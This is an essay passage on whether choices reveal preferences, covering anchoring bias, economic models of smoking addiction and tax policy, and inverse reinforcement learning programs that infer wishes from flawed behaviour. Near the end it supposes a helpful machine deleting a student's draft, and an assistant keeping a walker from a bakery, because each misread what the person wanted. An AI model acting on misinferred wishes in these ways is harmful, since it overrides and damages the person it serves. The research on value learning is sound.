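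For example, suppose someone is valuing an attractive chocolate bar. Their pre-conscious system has learned that attractive bars are worth £2 more than ordinary ones, and that products are worth £4 more when a high number is nearby and £4 less when a low number is. It passes only the total to the conscious system, which is £6 above an ordinary bar if the number is high and £2 below if it is low. The conscious system knows that today's number is random. If it expects looks and numbers to matter about equally in general, its best guess is that half of any total comes from the number, so it halves the total.

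| Value compared with an ordinary bar | High number | Low number |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conscious feeling | +£6 | −£2 |
| Considered judgement of one bar alone | +£3 | −£1 |
| Considered judgement when both cases are side by side | +£2 | +£2 |

Conscious thought reduces the effect of the number from £8 to £4 but can't remove it. When the two cases are compared side by side, only the number differs, so the conscious system can work out how much it contributes and subtract it. Cunningham defines a bias as the difference between a person's judgement and the one they would reach by pooling all the information in both systems. Here the pooled judgement is +£2.

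That standard handles a case where Armstrong's assumption α fails, in which a buyer pays more for salted chocolate without noticing the salt. If salt makes the chocolate more enjoyable, the pooled judgement includes its effect, so the extra payment is not a bias. The pooled judgement excludes the wheel's number because the buyer knows it is random. But the standard assumes that the chocolate has some true value to the buyer that both systems are trying to estimate.

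The model also suggests a test for telling biases from preferences. If a feature affects people's choices when they see options separately, but the effect shrinks when they compare two options that differ only in that feature, Cunningham would call the effect an implicit bias. If the effect stays the same, it is an explicit preference. In a 2013 experiment by Mazar and colleagues, the prices people named for goods depended on which sale prices were most common in a lottery, though the lottery had no bearing on what the goods were worth to them. The difference almost disappeared when people considered both lotteries together. Christopher Hsee found that people would pay more for seven ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup than for eight ounces that did not quite fill a larger one, but would pay more for the eight ounces when they saw both. Cunningham notes that such comparisons are rare,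 and the 2015 paper cites none for ordinary anchoring.

The test needs only behavioural data, but interpreting its result requires assuming that direct comparisons show people's wishes more clearly. Someone who favours candidates with a certain accent may treat two applicants equally when they sit side by side, because favouritism would be embarrassing, but still prefer the one with the accent. Cunningham accepts a related point, that it would be evidence against the model if people were consistent only while someone was watching.

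Some inner pulls may be wishes. Cunningham's other animal, the bulldog, drags its owner towards what the dog wants. Someone afraid on a glass bridge knows that it is safe, but the fear still influences them. A person dragged by a bulldog can take the same path as one following a bloodhound, so an observer may not be able to tell them apart. Even an observer who could see the bulldog would have to decide whether its wants count as the owner's.

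Cunningham and Lieder disagree about what should weaken anchoring. In Cunningham's account, people can't consciously tell why they have a feeling, so offering money should help only until they are paying attention. In Lieder's, people stop adjusting because thinking takes time and effort, so higher stakes should keep reducing the error. The bus experiments and the review's finding about incentives favour Lieder, although the first bus experiment paid at most one cent per prediction, which may have done little more than hold people's attention. Röseler's studies found no effect of time, which fits Cunningham better.

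### Can a cost excuse any error?

Any stopping point can be made optimal by assuming a suitable penalty for each step of thinking. In the worked example, someone who takes two steps is behaving optimally if the penalty per step is between 5 and 10, and someone who never leaves the anchor is behaving optimally if it is more than 20. An observer who sees only the estimates can therefore always describe a careless thinker as an efficient one with a high penalty for thinking. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, because nobody has observed the penalty.

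The natural reply is to measure the effort of a step separately from the error it is supposed to excuse. We could time people's steps and find out how much they will pay to avoid similar effort in other tasks. We could also estimate the effort from one situation and use it to predict what people do in another. Suppose someone takes two steps, which puts the effort of a step between 5 and 10 for them, and we then double the penalty for each unit of error. The first four steps now reduce the penalty by 40, 20, 10 and 5, so this person should take three. If they still stop after two, no single value for the effort of a step explains both results, and the excuse fails.

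Lieder and colleagues' design has some of this strength, because they set the charges for time and error before anyone made a prediction. The results could have shown that people ignored the charges, but they didn't. However, the researchers controlled only the points and did not separately measure the effort of thinking, which would have to be the excuse for a shopper who anchors when nobody is charging for time.

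Suppose a shopper stops adjusting his estimate early because arithmetic frightens him. If we count the fear as part of the machine, he is right to stop early. If we count it as another bias, the fear itself is the error. Measuring how strongly he avoids arithmetic, however accurately, will not settle which way to count it. Bounded optimality requires a boundary between the machine and its program, and while engineers can usually draw one for a computer, a brain has no ready-made boundary. If we count all of a person's habits as part of the machine, it can run only the program it is already running, and everyone is perfectly rational. If we count none of the person's limits, we return to the classical standard of rationality. Any boundary between these extremes is a normative assumption, though facts about what people can learn to do differently may make some boundaries more reasonable than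 others.

### What is left of the verdict

People who call anchoring a bias usually mean, at least, that nobody really wants to pay a price because it is close to a random number. These theories assume this but do not prove it. In each, the person is estimating something, and the number is a starting point or a clue. The bus forecaster who stops early would gladly take the right answer if it required no more effort, and Cunningham's shopper already knows that the number is irrelevant. One could still add a taste for matching numbers to the theories, as with Armstrong's bidder.

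People may also mean that the shopper is thinking badly, and in that sense the near-universal judgement looks less secure. Whether they are right depends on how much time and effort thinking takes, how useful nearby numbers are in ordinary life, and what we count as part of the machine doing the thinking, so two shoppers with the same digits and the same prices could deserve different verdicts. Resource rationality also explains why people stop adjusting their estimates early better than it explains why they would start from a number they know to be random, which seems the most foolish part of the social security experiment.

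Armstrong's formula, ¾V(X) + ¼n, includes a valuation V(X) that would remain if we took the number away. Ariely and colleagues suspect that for many goods people have no such valuation until someone asks. The people who heard the scream without a number wanted 44 cents to hear it again, but something else may have set that figure. The UCLA results make this less worrying, because prices there barely moved with the number, as we would expect if students had fairly settled values. If Ariely and colleagues are right, an assistant who wanted to undo the effect of the digits could be confident that a student would rather have the keyboard than the trackball, but couldn't tell whether the keyboard was worth $16 or $56 to that student.

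## The smoker: rational addiction or repeated mistake

A woman says in the morning that she would like to give up smoking, and in the evening she lights a cigarette. She is human, so the human-likeness assumption is as safe for her as for anyone. Economists have nevertheless built several models of her behaviour, all recognisably models of a person, that imply different answers about whether she wants the cigarette.

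Suppose tonight's cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth $1.00 more than its price. It also does later harm, by damaging her health and strengthening her cravings. A *rational addict* weighs this harm correctly. A *present-biased* smoker gives the present extra weight over all later times, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting, so tonight she counts the later harm at nine-tenths of its value. A *cue-driven* smoker weighs the harm correctly until a cue such as the smell of smoke triggers her, and then she smokes however great the harm is.

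| Smoker | Later costs | Yesterday's plan for tonight | Tonight | Tonight, with a 6-cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addict | $0.80 | smoke | smokes | smokes and pays |
| Present-biased | $1.05 | don't smoke | smokes | doesn't smoke |
| Cue-driven | $1.05 | don't smoke | smokes after a cue | smokes after a cue and pays |

Tonight the present-biased smoker counts the later costs as only 94.5 cents, so she smokes. The tax lowers the net value of the pleasure to 94 cents, so she keeps to her plan not to smoke. The rational addict still smokes and is 6 cents worse off. The cue-driven smoker also pays the tax, on a cigarette she had hoped to avoid. An observer who saw only that all three smoked tonight, before the tax, could not tell which of them it would help.

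### Planning for tomorrow's craving

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts follow a consistent plan to maximise their utility over time. In their model, a smoker's utility at any moment depends on her cigarettes c, her other purchases y and a stock S left by past smoking. The stock changes at the rate

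c − δS,

so each cigarette adds to it and a fraction δ wears off in each unit of time. A larger stock makes her worse off overall but can make the next cigarette more enjoyable. She knows all this, so for her the *full price* of a cigarette is the shop price plus the money value of the future harm.

Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. A larger stock pulls her both ways, because it increases her enjoyment of the next cigarette but also the future harm from smoking it. In the simplest version of the model, enjoyment wins when

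(ρ + 2δ)·α_cS > −α_SS.

Here α_cS measures how much the stock adds to the enjoyment of one more cigarette, −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from extra stock grows, and ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, although they plan as consistently as anyone else.

When the addiction is strong enough, a person's smoking dwindles to nothing if their stock of past smoking is below a threshold, and climbs to a high level if it is above. This would explain why few people smoke only a little. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly. A divorce or a war can push someone over the threshold and leave them hooked after the stress has passed. Critics had objected that a theory of rational addiction implies that addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted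 because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them.

As evidence of foresight, they cite an estimate that Americans smoked 34 per cent fewer cigarettes per head 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smoking among men in their early twenties fell by over a third, although the harm was decades away. This shows that many people take distant harm into account, but not that they give it full weight, since a present-biased smoker would also respond to bad news about her lungs.

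### When a cue takes over

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from three premises: addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and they understand this weakness and try to manage it. A less technical account, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), describes a person with two modes. She chooses what she most prefers in the cold mode, but in the hot mode she takes the drug whether or not she prefers to.

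Each week she chooses whether to go out where people are smoking, stay at home, or enter treatment. Going out is the most enjoyable but the most likely to put her in the hot mode. Her past smoking also raises the risk, and the rest is chance. For a drug resembling cigarettes, Bernheim and Rangel set the highest risk of unwanted use at 25 per cent a week. Their simulated smoker deliberately smokes while the damage to her health is slight, tries to stop once it becomes serious, and then alternates between smoking deliberately and trying to abstain.

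So one woman can smoke two identical cigarettes, one because she wants it and the other by mistake. Bernheim and Rangel compare the mistake to one that American visitors make in London when they look only left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. If their choices always revealed their preferences, we would have to conclude that they like looking left or want to be hit by cars.

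### Taxes announced in advance

Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that people will smoke less as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more. Smoking now makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable, which is less of a benefit to someone who expects to smoke fewer of them. Earlier researchers had tested this by checking whether smoking was lower in the years before a price rise. But of 160 changes in American state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, only eight became law a year or more before they took effect, so smokers could hardly have known that far ahead that prices would rise.

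Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, looked instead at the months after a state had enacted a cigarette tax rise but before it began collecting the new tax. Sales rose in those months because people stocked up. Californians bought 6.68 packs per head in November 1988, when the state announced a rise from 10 to 35 cents, and 8.71 packs in December, the last month before it took effect.

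To find out how much people were actually smoking, Gruber and Köszegi used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which state how many cigarettes each mother smoked. There are about four million births a year. Once a tax rise was on the way, mothers smoked about 1.8 per cent less for every 10 per cent it would add to the price. The effect was a little smaller after allowing for separate trends in each state. New mothers are not typical smokers, and the estimate is only a little over twice its standard error, but the result is good evidence that smokers do not ignore the future altogether.

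Cutting down before a price rise does not show that smokers are rational addicts. Gruber and Köszegi put present-biased smokers into Becker and Murphy's model and found that they also cut down in advance, provided the habit is addictive enough. In principle, how strongly smokers respond to rises one month away, two months away and so on would reveal how biased they are, but the data were too imprecise. Bernheim and Rangel, whose model also fits the finding, cite it as evidence that addicts try to manage their weakness.

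### A tax, no tax or a subsidy

If smokers are rational addicts, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others. One widely cited estimate put that harm at 33 cents a pack. Gruber, in *Smoking Internalities*, explains that such estimates are low because many smokers pay into Social Security all their working lives and die before they collect much of it. The estimate leaves out the costs of second-hand smoke, which other researchers put at 19 to 70 cents, and the long-run costs of low birth weight, at 42 to 72 cents.

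The harm smokers do to themselves is far larger. Gruber and Köszegi assume that smokers lose 6.1 years of life on average and value a year at the end of life at about $99,000, which puts the harm at $30.45 a pack. A smoker who counts everything after the present month at 90 per cent of its value overlooks a tenth of this harm, or about $3. The best tax is lower, because a smoker who knows her weakness already smokes less today to restrain herself later. It ranges from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how quickly the effects of past smoking fade and how strongly they drive present smoking.

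The lowest figures assume that smokers adjust very slowly to a new tax. In the data they adjusted quickly, and the change in the second six months was only about an eighth as large as in the first. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that the tax should be at least about $1 a pack, on top of any tax for harm to others. At the observed speed, their formula gives roughly $1.50 to $1.80 for the strengths of habit they consider, so $1 is cautious. The average American tax at the time was 65 cents.

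Bernheim and Rangel reach the opposite conclusion. Leaving aside harm to others, the best policy in their cigarette simulation is a subsidy of about 86 cents a pack, or 17 per cent of the price. They argue that a smoker in the hot mode buys cigarettes whatever they cost, so a tax takes most from the people who happen to meet the most cues, whose health and earnings may already be suffering. A subsidy paid for by everyone works like insurance against that bad luck. Cheaper cigarettes also encourage deliberate smoking, so the best subsidy balances this effect against the insurance benefit.

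| Model | Policy on price for the smoker's own sake | Policy on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | no tax or subsidy | leave it to the smoker, if she is well informed and markets work |
| Gruber and Köszegi | a tax of at least $1 a pack | help with self-control is valuable, but markets may not supply it |
| Bernheim and Rangel | a subsidy of about 86 cents a pack | pay 35 per cent of the cost |

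Gruber and Köszegi doubt that markets can supply self-control. If one firm sold an injection that makes smoking painful, another would profit by selling the antidote.

The 86 cents is too tentative to be a serious proposal. Bernheim and Rangel call their simulations preliminary and admit that their smokers probably respond less to price than real ones do, which makes a subsidy look safer than it is. When they chose both subsidies together, the one for cigarettes rose to 91 per cent of the price and the one for treatment fell to 12 per cent, and they could not explain why. The reason for the disagreement doesn't depend on these figures, though, because a tax can correct a decision that gives the future too little weight but does little to prevent a cigarette that someone would smoke at any price.

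The two sides also disagree about whether a tax helps poor smokers. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), Gruber and Köszegi argue that people on low incomes respond more to price and therefore gain more from a tax that helps them keep their resolutions. But if cues mostly drive their smoking, the tax mainly makes them poorer.

Each recommendation also relies on a normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel take the smoker's preferences to be the ones she acts on in the cold mode. Gruber and Köszegi use her long-run preferences, which are the ones she would have when voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow. They partly defend this choice by showing that a small tax makes her better off at every moment by the standards she holds at that moment. Smoking slightly less today is almost no loss to her, because she was already smoking the amount that seemed best to her,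 and she gains from smoking less in future. This justifies some tax without favouring her long-run preferences, but to work out how large it should be, we still have to decide which of her preferences count.

Some policies do reasonably well under all three models. Bernheim and Rangel suggest selling a drug only to people who order it the day before. A craving would then usually pass before the drug arrived, while a rational addict would only have to plan ahead.

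### Paying to lose an option

Better evidence comes from how smokers try to influence their future choices. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. A rational addict might buy a quitting aid, but she has no use for a self-control device, because if she doesn't intend to smoke, making cigarettes less attractive changes nothing.

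People do use such devices. Some smokers bet with friends that they will quit, and participants in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Some people addicted to alcohol take a drug that makes them ill if they drink, and some people with addictions enter locked clinics because they expect cravings and don't trust themselves to resist.

Smokers also fail to quit when they say they will. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of the students who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, about the same share as among those who expected to continue (72 per cent). A defender of rational addiction could say that people try to quit as a gamble, in case it proves easy. Gruber and Köszegi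 find this hard to believe, given that the average smoker tries every eight and a half months.

This evidence counts against Becker and Murphy's original model, but it doesn't prove that anyone makes mistakes. In a theory by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, people have preferences about which options they face, as well as about what they end up with. Someone may throw away her cigarettes because she dislikes having to resist them. In this theory, she acts on her preferences both when she throws them away and when she gives in to a temptation she could not remove. The absence of commitment doesn't prove that a smoker is rational either, because a present-biased smoker who is unaware of her bias sees no need to commit.

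Present-biased and cue-driven smokers may both want commitment, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. Bernheim and Rangel suggest comparing people's intentions with their actions, for example by using the share of smokers who decide to quit and relapse within a week to estimate how often cues cause mistakes. But present-biased smokers also break resolutions within a week. It would be more informative to test whether relapses follow cues when the price and the smoker's mood are unchanged, and whether a higher price prevents those relapses.

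Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarely so clear. American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after the war than other young male addicts did. Bernheim and Rangel think this is because the soldiers encountered few familiar cues at home. Becker and Murphy attribute such addictions to the stress of war, which ended at about the time the soldiers returned home.

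A single model may also not fit all smokers. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. If some smokers are rational addicts and others are present-biased or cue-driven, any single tax will be wrong for many of them.

### Wanting without liking

Bernheim and Rangel's main evidence that addiction involves mistakes comes from brain research. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *wanting*, an impulse to pursue something, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two normally go together. When researchers repeatedly gave monkeys a signal followed by a reward, the monkeys' dopamine system responded at first to the reward and later to the signal. Its response to the signal was proportional to the size of the expected reward. Bernheim and Rangel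 interpret this system as a quick way of forecasting pleasure.

Other experiments separate wanting from liking. Researchers can judge how much rats like a taste from their facial expressions. Stimulating or suppressing the dopamine system did not change those expressions. Injecting amphetamine into part of that system made rats want rewards more without liking them more. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the pleasure users reported from amphetamine or nicotine.

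According to Bernheim and Rangel, addictive drugs trigger dopamine directly, so the brain learns to expect far more pleasure than the drug provides. A familiar cue then makes a smoker crave a cigarette out of proportion to how much she will enjoy it. She can't correct this expectation, though she can try to resist the craving it causes.

This is good evidence that people can be driven to take something by more than the pleasure it gives them. It doesn't show that a particular cigarette was a mistake, because the smoker may also have thought about it and decided she wanted it. It also doesn't show that liking is the true measure of preference. Bernheim and Rangel assume that both ways of forecasting serve one goal, good experiences. But a novelist may feel driven to finish a book that gives her little pleasure, and few people would call that a malfunction. The difference between wanting and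 liking doesn't justify calling the smoker's craving an error and the novelist's drive a preference, so we need another reason to do so.

The science is also less settled than Bernheim and Rangel suggested when they wrote of a growing consensus. According to Bickel (2017), the field has many theories of addiction and has not yet agreed on a common framework, though some theories have begun to converge.

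### Are choices enough?

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer deny that economists need such evidence at all and defend an economics that is only about choices. On this view, saying that someone prefers smoking means that she would choose it. If an addict's purchases are consistent enough, an economist can describe her as maximising a utility function, and no brain scan can refute the description, because it is not about her brain. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes that they don't object to economists taking ideas for models from psychology. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* grants that a study of cats could never disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but criticises how far they take the point.

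Camerer replies in *The case for mindful economics* that this is partly just a definition of economics, which nobody can argue with. He adds that brain evidence can help decide between theories that fit the same choices. In one study, people who minded unknown odds less had less activity in a region at the front of the brain. The researchers extended this pattern to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage to that region would score 0.85 on a measure of attitudes to unknown odds. The patients' choices later gave a score of 0.82.

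That prediction is impressive, and it shows that economists can use brain data to learn something about choices they haven't yet observed. But it doesn't establish whether disliking unknown odds is a taste or an error. Identifying mistakes is a further step, which Bernheim and Rangel try to take. They argue that data on consumption alone can never show how often people make mistakes, since one can always insist that people prefer whatever they choose.

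Gul and Pesendorfer's position is consistent as long as economists only want to predict what people will buy. If "prefers" means "would choose", a smoker can't choose against her preferences, and the question of whether she is making a mistake doesn't arise. But economists who conclude that the government should leave her alone for her own good also need to assume that what she would choose is good for her.

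Bernheim and Rangel accept that giving up this premise is dangerous, because governments could then condemn almost any way of life as a mistake. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, mainly because it departed from what they considered normal. Bernheim and Rangel therefore want strong scientific evidence of a fault in how people decide before anyone overrules their choices.

Evidence from the brain may still be needed even when we can observe more choices, or better-designed ones. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (Ridout, 2021) gives an example in which a person's choices from every possible set of options still support opposite accounts of him. He has to choose a room in which to watch a film, and the options are film A alone, film B alone, or film A with a disabled stranger.

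| Rooms available | His choice |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone | A alone |
| B alone, A with the stranger | B alone |
| A alone, A with the stranger | A with the stranger |
| all three | B alone |

He seems prejudiced, because he avoids the stranger only when he can pretend to have chosen a different film. When both rooms are showing the same film, he has no excuse. But a theory of how people justify their choices also allows the opposite explanation: he would rather sit with the stranger but can't justify it to himself when film B is showing in an empty room. The theory can establish only that he prefers film A to film B.

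Ridout rules out the second account by requiring each acceptable excuse to be a consistent ranking of the options. Suppose the chooser would most like to watch film A with the stranger, then film A alone, then film B. When all three rooms are available he takes B, his least favourite, which he would do only if every acceptable ranking put B first. He could then never justify choosing film A alone over film B. But he does choose it when those are the only two rooms, so the second account fails and the prejudiced one remains.

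The requirement is reasonable, but it comes from Ridout, not from the man's choices. A man who accepted inconsistent excuses could make all four choices and still like the stranger's company. The example also simplifies the experiment behind it, which Melvin Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. It gives one man the four choices that were most common in different groups of people. Ridout notes that the data also fit a population in which everyone picks the option they like best and tastes differ.

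## The walker and the doughnut shop: programs that infer wishes from flawed choices

Economists built several models of the smoker and argued about which was right. Machine-learning researchers who want a program to infer people's wishes must also choose a model of the person, because the program needs a specification of how wishes lead to actions. Their assumptions about human design are therefore explicit, and they can test what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

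They work in inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would let it do a job well. Their original method looked for a reward function that made the observed behaviour better than every alternative by a clear margin, so it didn't allow for mistakes by the agent being observed.

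Most later programs assume noisy rationality, which they model with the softmax rule. This rule makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's expected value and σ is the amount of randomness. Mistakes that lose little value are therefore more common than mistakes that lose a lot. To infer wishes, the program favours reward functions under which the rule makes the observed actions probable.

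Random noise is a poor model of errors that always go the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A program that treats errors only as random noise might predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

### A doughnut now or a meal later

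One error of this kind comes from hyperbolic discounting, which the present-biased smoker showed in a simplified form. In the full form, a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly over a long one. Its present value is

value / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures the person's impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a walker is three minutes from a doughnut worth 10 to her and five minutes from a healthy meal worth 18. The short route to the meal goes past the doughnut shop.

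| Where she is | Doughnut | Healthy meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5 | 18/(1 + 5) = 3 |
| At the shop door | 10/(1 + 0) = 10 | 18/(1 + 2) = 6 |

She prefers the meal when she sets out and the doughnut when she reaches the door. This could not happen with exponential discounting, in which each minute of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. The meal is always two minutes further off than the doughnut, so she would prefer the same one at the door as she did at the start.

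What she does depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* walker expects to go on feeling as she does now, so she takes the short route and ends up with a doughnut. A *sophisticated* walker knows that she would give in. If a side street avoids the shop and adds one minute, the meal is six minutes away and worth 18/7, or about 2.6, slightly more than the doughnut's 2.5, so she takes the side street. If the side street added two minutes, the meal would be worth only 2.25, and she would walk to the doughnut shop on purpose. Both walkers would then take the same route and eat the same doughnut, but only the naive one would have abandoned a plan.

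### What a program made of the walks

Evans and colleagues drew a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. On one walk, a person ignores the doughnut branch nearer to the start and takes the shortest route towards the café, but turns into the other branch on the way. On another, the person reaches the café by a long route that avoids the tempting branch. Neither walk makes much sense for someone who knows the area, has no biases and cares only about where to eat.

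The program modelled many possible walkers, who differed in how much they liked each place, what they believed about which places were open, whether they were naive, sophisticated or free of discounting, how steeply they discounted, and how noisy their choices were. Each place offered an immediate pleasure and a later one, so a doughnut could be tempting without being the best choice overall. The program then used Bayes's rule to calculate which combinations of these traits best explained a walk.

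When Evans and colleagues had the program assume that the walker knew the area, there were two possible explanations for the walk that ended in a doughnut. Either her choices were very noisy, or she was naive and liked the café more than the doughnuts, but not by too much. The example with k = 1 shows why this preference has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal is worth an unknown amount m. The walker set out for the meal, so m/6 is more than 2.5. She gave in at the door, so m/3 is less than 10. The meal must therefore be worth between 15 and 30. A perfectly patient walker who went straight to the café would have shown only that m is more than 10.

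An observer can therefore learn more about someone's wishes from an error than from a correct choice, provided the observer knows what kind of error it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they want, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

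The program could also allow for false beliefs. Someone who took the long route to the café may have been heading for the noodle shop, not knowing it was closed. When the program gave the walker a strong belief that the shop was open, the walk was most plausible if the walker also liked noodles a great deal. Without that belief, the walk was not evidence about whether the walker liked noodles.

In a third case, the same person made three trips, two ending at the doughnut chain and one at the café. The program gave a 59 per cent chance that the walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise. The two versions reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence because the researchers had allowed for different errors in each.

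### People as the standard

The walker was a line on a map, so it had no real wishes to check these conclusions against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the program's conclusions with people's, assuming that people are good at interpreting simple, familiar behaviour.

In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw one walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, and simple preferences were more common than temptation. The program agreed with people about the three leading explanations of each walk. It scored temptation lower in the second experiment because a naive walker produces that walk only if the values fall within a narrow range,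 like the range from 15 to 30 above.

The third experiment is weaker evidence. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent said the walker preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the program's 59 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence, and 27 people out of 50 is only a slim majority. A more telling result is that about half of them chose the café even though the walker had gone for doughnuts twice as often.

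The researchers list finding an alternative to this standard as a priority. The experiments show that a program given the right list of human errors can infer what a walker wants from the route roughly as people do. That doesn't establish that people infer it correctly, and the same doubt applies to the alien's human teachers.

### Learning the errors from examples

Someone had to put hyperbolic discounting on that list, and a program may explain behaviour badly if the real error is a different one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a helpful machine might then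 delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the errors from data. It can't do so from behaviour alone, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, so they tried adding three assumptions:

- The person plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- The person is close to rational.
- The researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

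They combined the assumption of consistent planning with each of the others in turn. In one method, the program studied 7,000 tasks with known rewards, trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, and used that network to infer the rewards in 1,000 further tasks. In the other, the program had no known rewards, so it first trained a network to imitate simulated rational agents and used it to make an initial guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the person's choices.

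The "people" were simulated agents moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, and others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. To score a method, the researchers planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred, and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this plan collected, as a percentage:

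| Simulated agent | Program assumes rationality | Program assumes noisy rationality | Program learns planner, some rewards known | Program learns planner from a near-rational start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Rational | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

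On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural networks planned imprecisely. For a rational agent, Shah and colleagues got 98.1 per cent by replacing the network with an exact calculation, compared with 86 to 89 per cent when the program had to learn the planner. They concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from flexibility, and recommended a compromise between learning from data and using what is known about human biases.

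The test is also rather lenient. A program that found the best square on the grid could plan a good route to it without identifying why the agent had wandered, which probably explains how the assumption of rationality scored 86.4 per cent with naive agents. To help a person with temptation, a program would also need to identify why they give in.

When the researchers removed the near-rational start and let the program fit the planner and the rewards together from scratch, its score fell to 2.6 per cent, roughly what it would have got from rewards unrelated to the real ones. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. On grids with new walls, it predicted 72 per cent of a rational agent's moves, against 64 per cent with the near-rational start. The exact calculation that recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves are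 often equally good. In this experiment, good predictions were not a sign that a program had correctly inferred what the agent wanted.

### How much a small mistake matters

Any model of human planning will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether slight errors in the model lead to slight errors about people's wishes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this mathematically. They suppose that the person has a true reward function R\* and a planner g, while the program assumes a different planner f. The program then settles on a reward function R with

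f(R) = g(R\*),

so its account fits the behaviour perfectly. They measure the error by a distance between R and R\* that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they have little to do with each other.

Getting σ wrong is harmless if the program assumes noisy rationality, because it still ranks the policies correctly. Doubling both the noise and all the values leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the program misjudges only how strongly the person wants things. The program that did badly with noisy agents in the table above had assumed no noise at all, so its result doesn't conflict with this one.

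A wrong discount factor is a different matter. Suppose a walker can go straight to the park or stop at a bakery first, and the bakery makes the trip better by 5. She multiplies rewards one step later by 0.91, while the program assumes 0.90. The program could explain her choice by a reward of 5 for entering the bakery. It could equally use a reward of 905 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving, because

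905 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 5.

Suppose an assistant plans for her with those rewards and her real discount factor. The bakery then has a value of 905 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −5, so the assistant keeps her away from it. Skalse and Abate prove that something similar can happen in any environment where actions affect what happens, however close the two discount factors are. In the worst case, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is at least 0.5.

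They prove the same for mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes. A driver who steers right on an icy road might be equally likely to go directly right or to slide diagonally to either side of that direction. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going directly right and 2 for each diagonal. We can't tell from her behaviour on ice which reward she has. On a dry road, where steering right always takes her directly right, an assistant should steer right under the first reward but not the second.

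A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself. Someone who very slightly likes a thing behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly dislikes it. Requiring every reward function to have a certain minimum size doesn't exclude such faint wishes, because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel out, as in the bakery.

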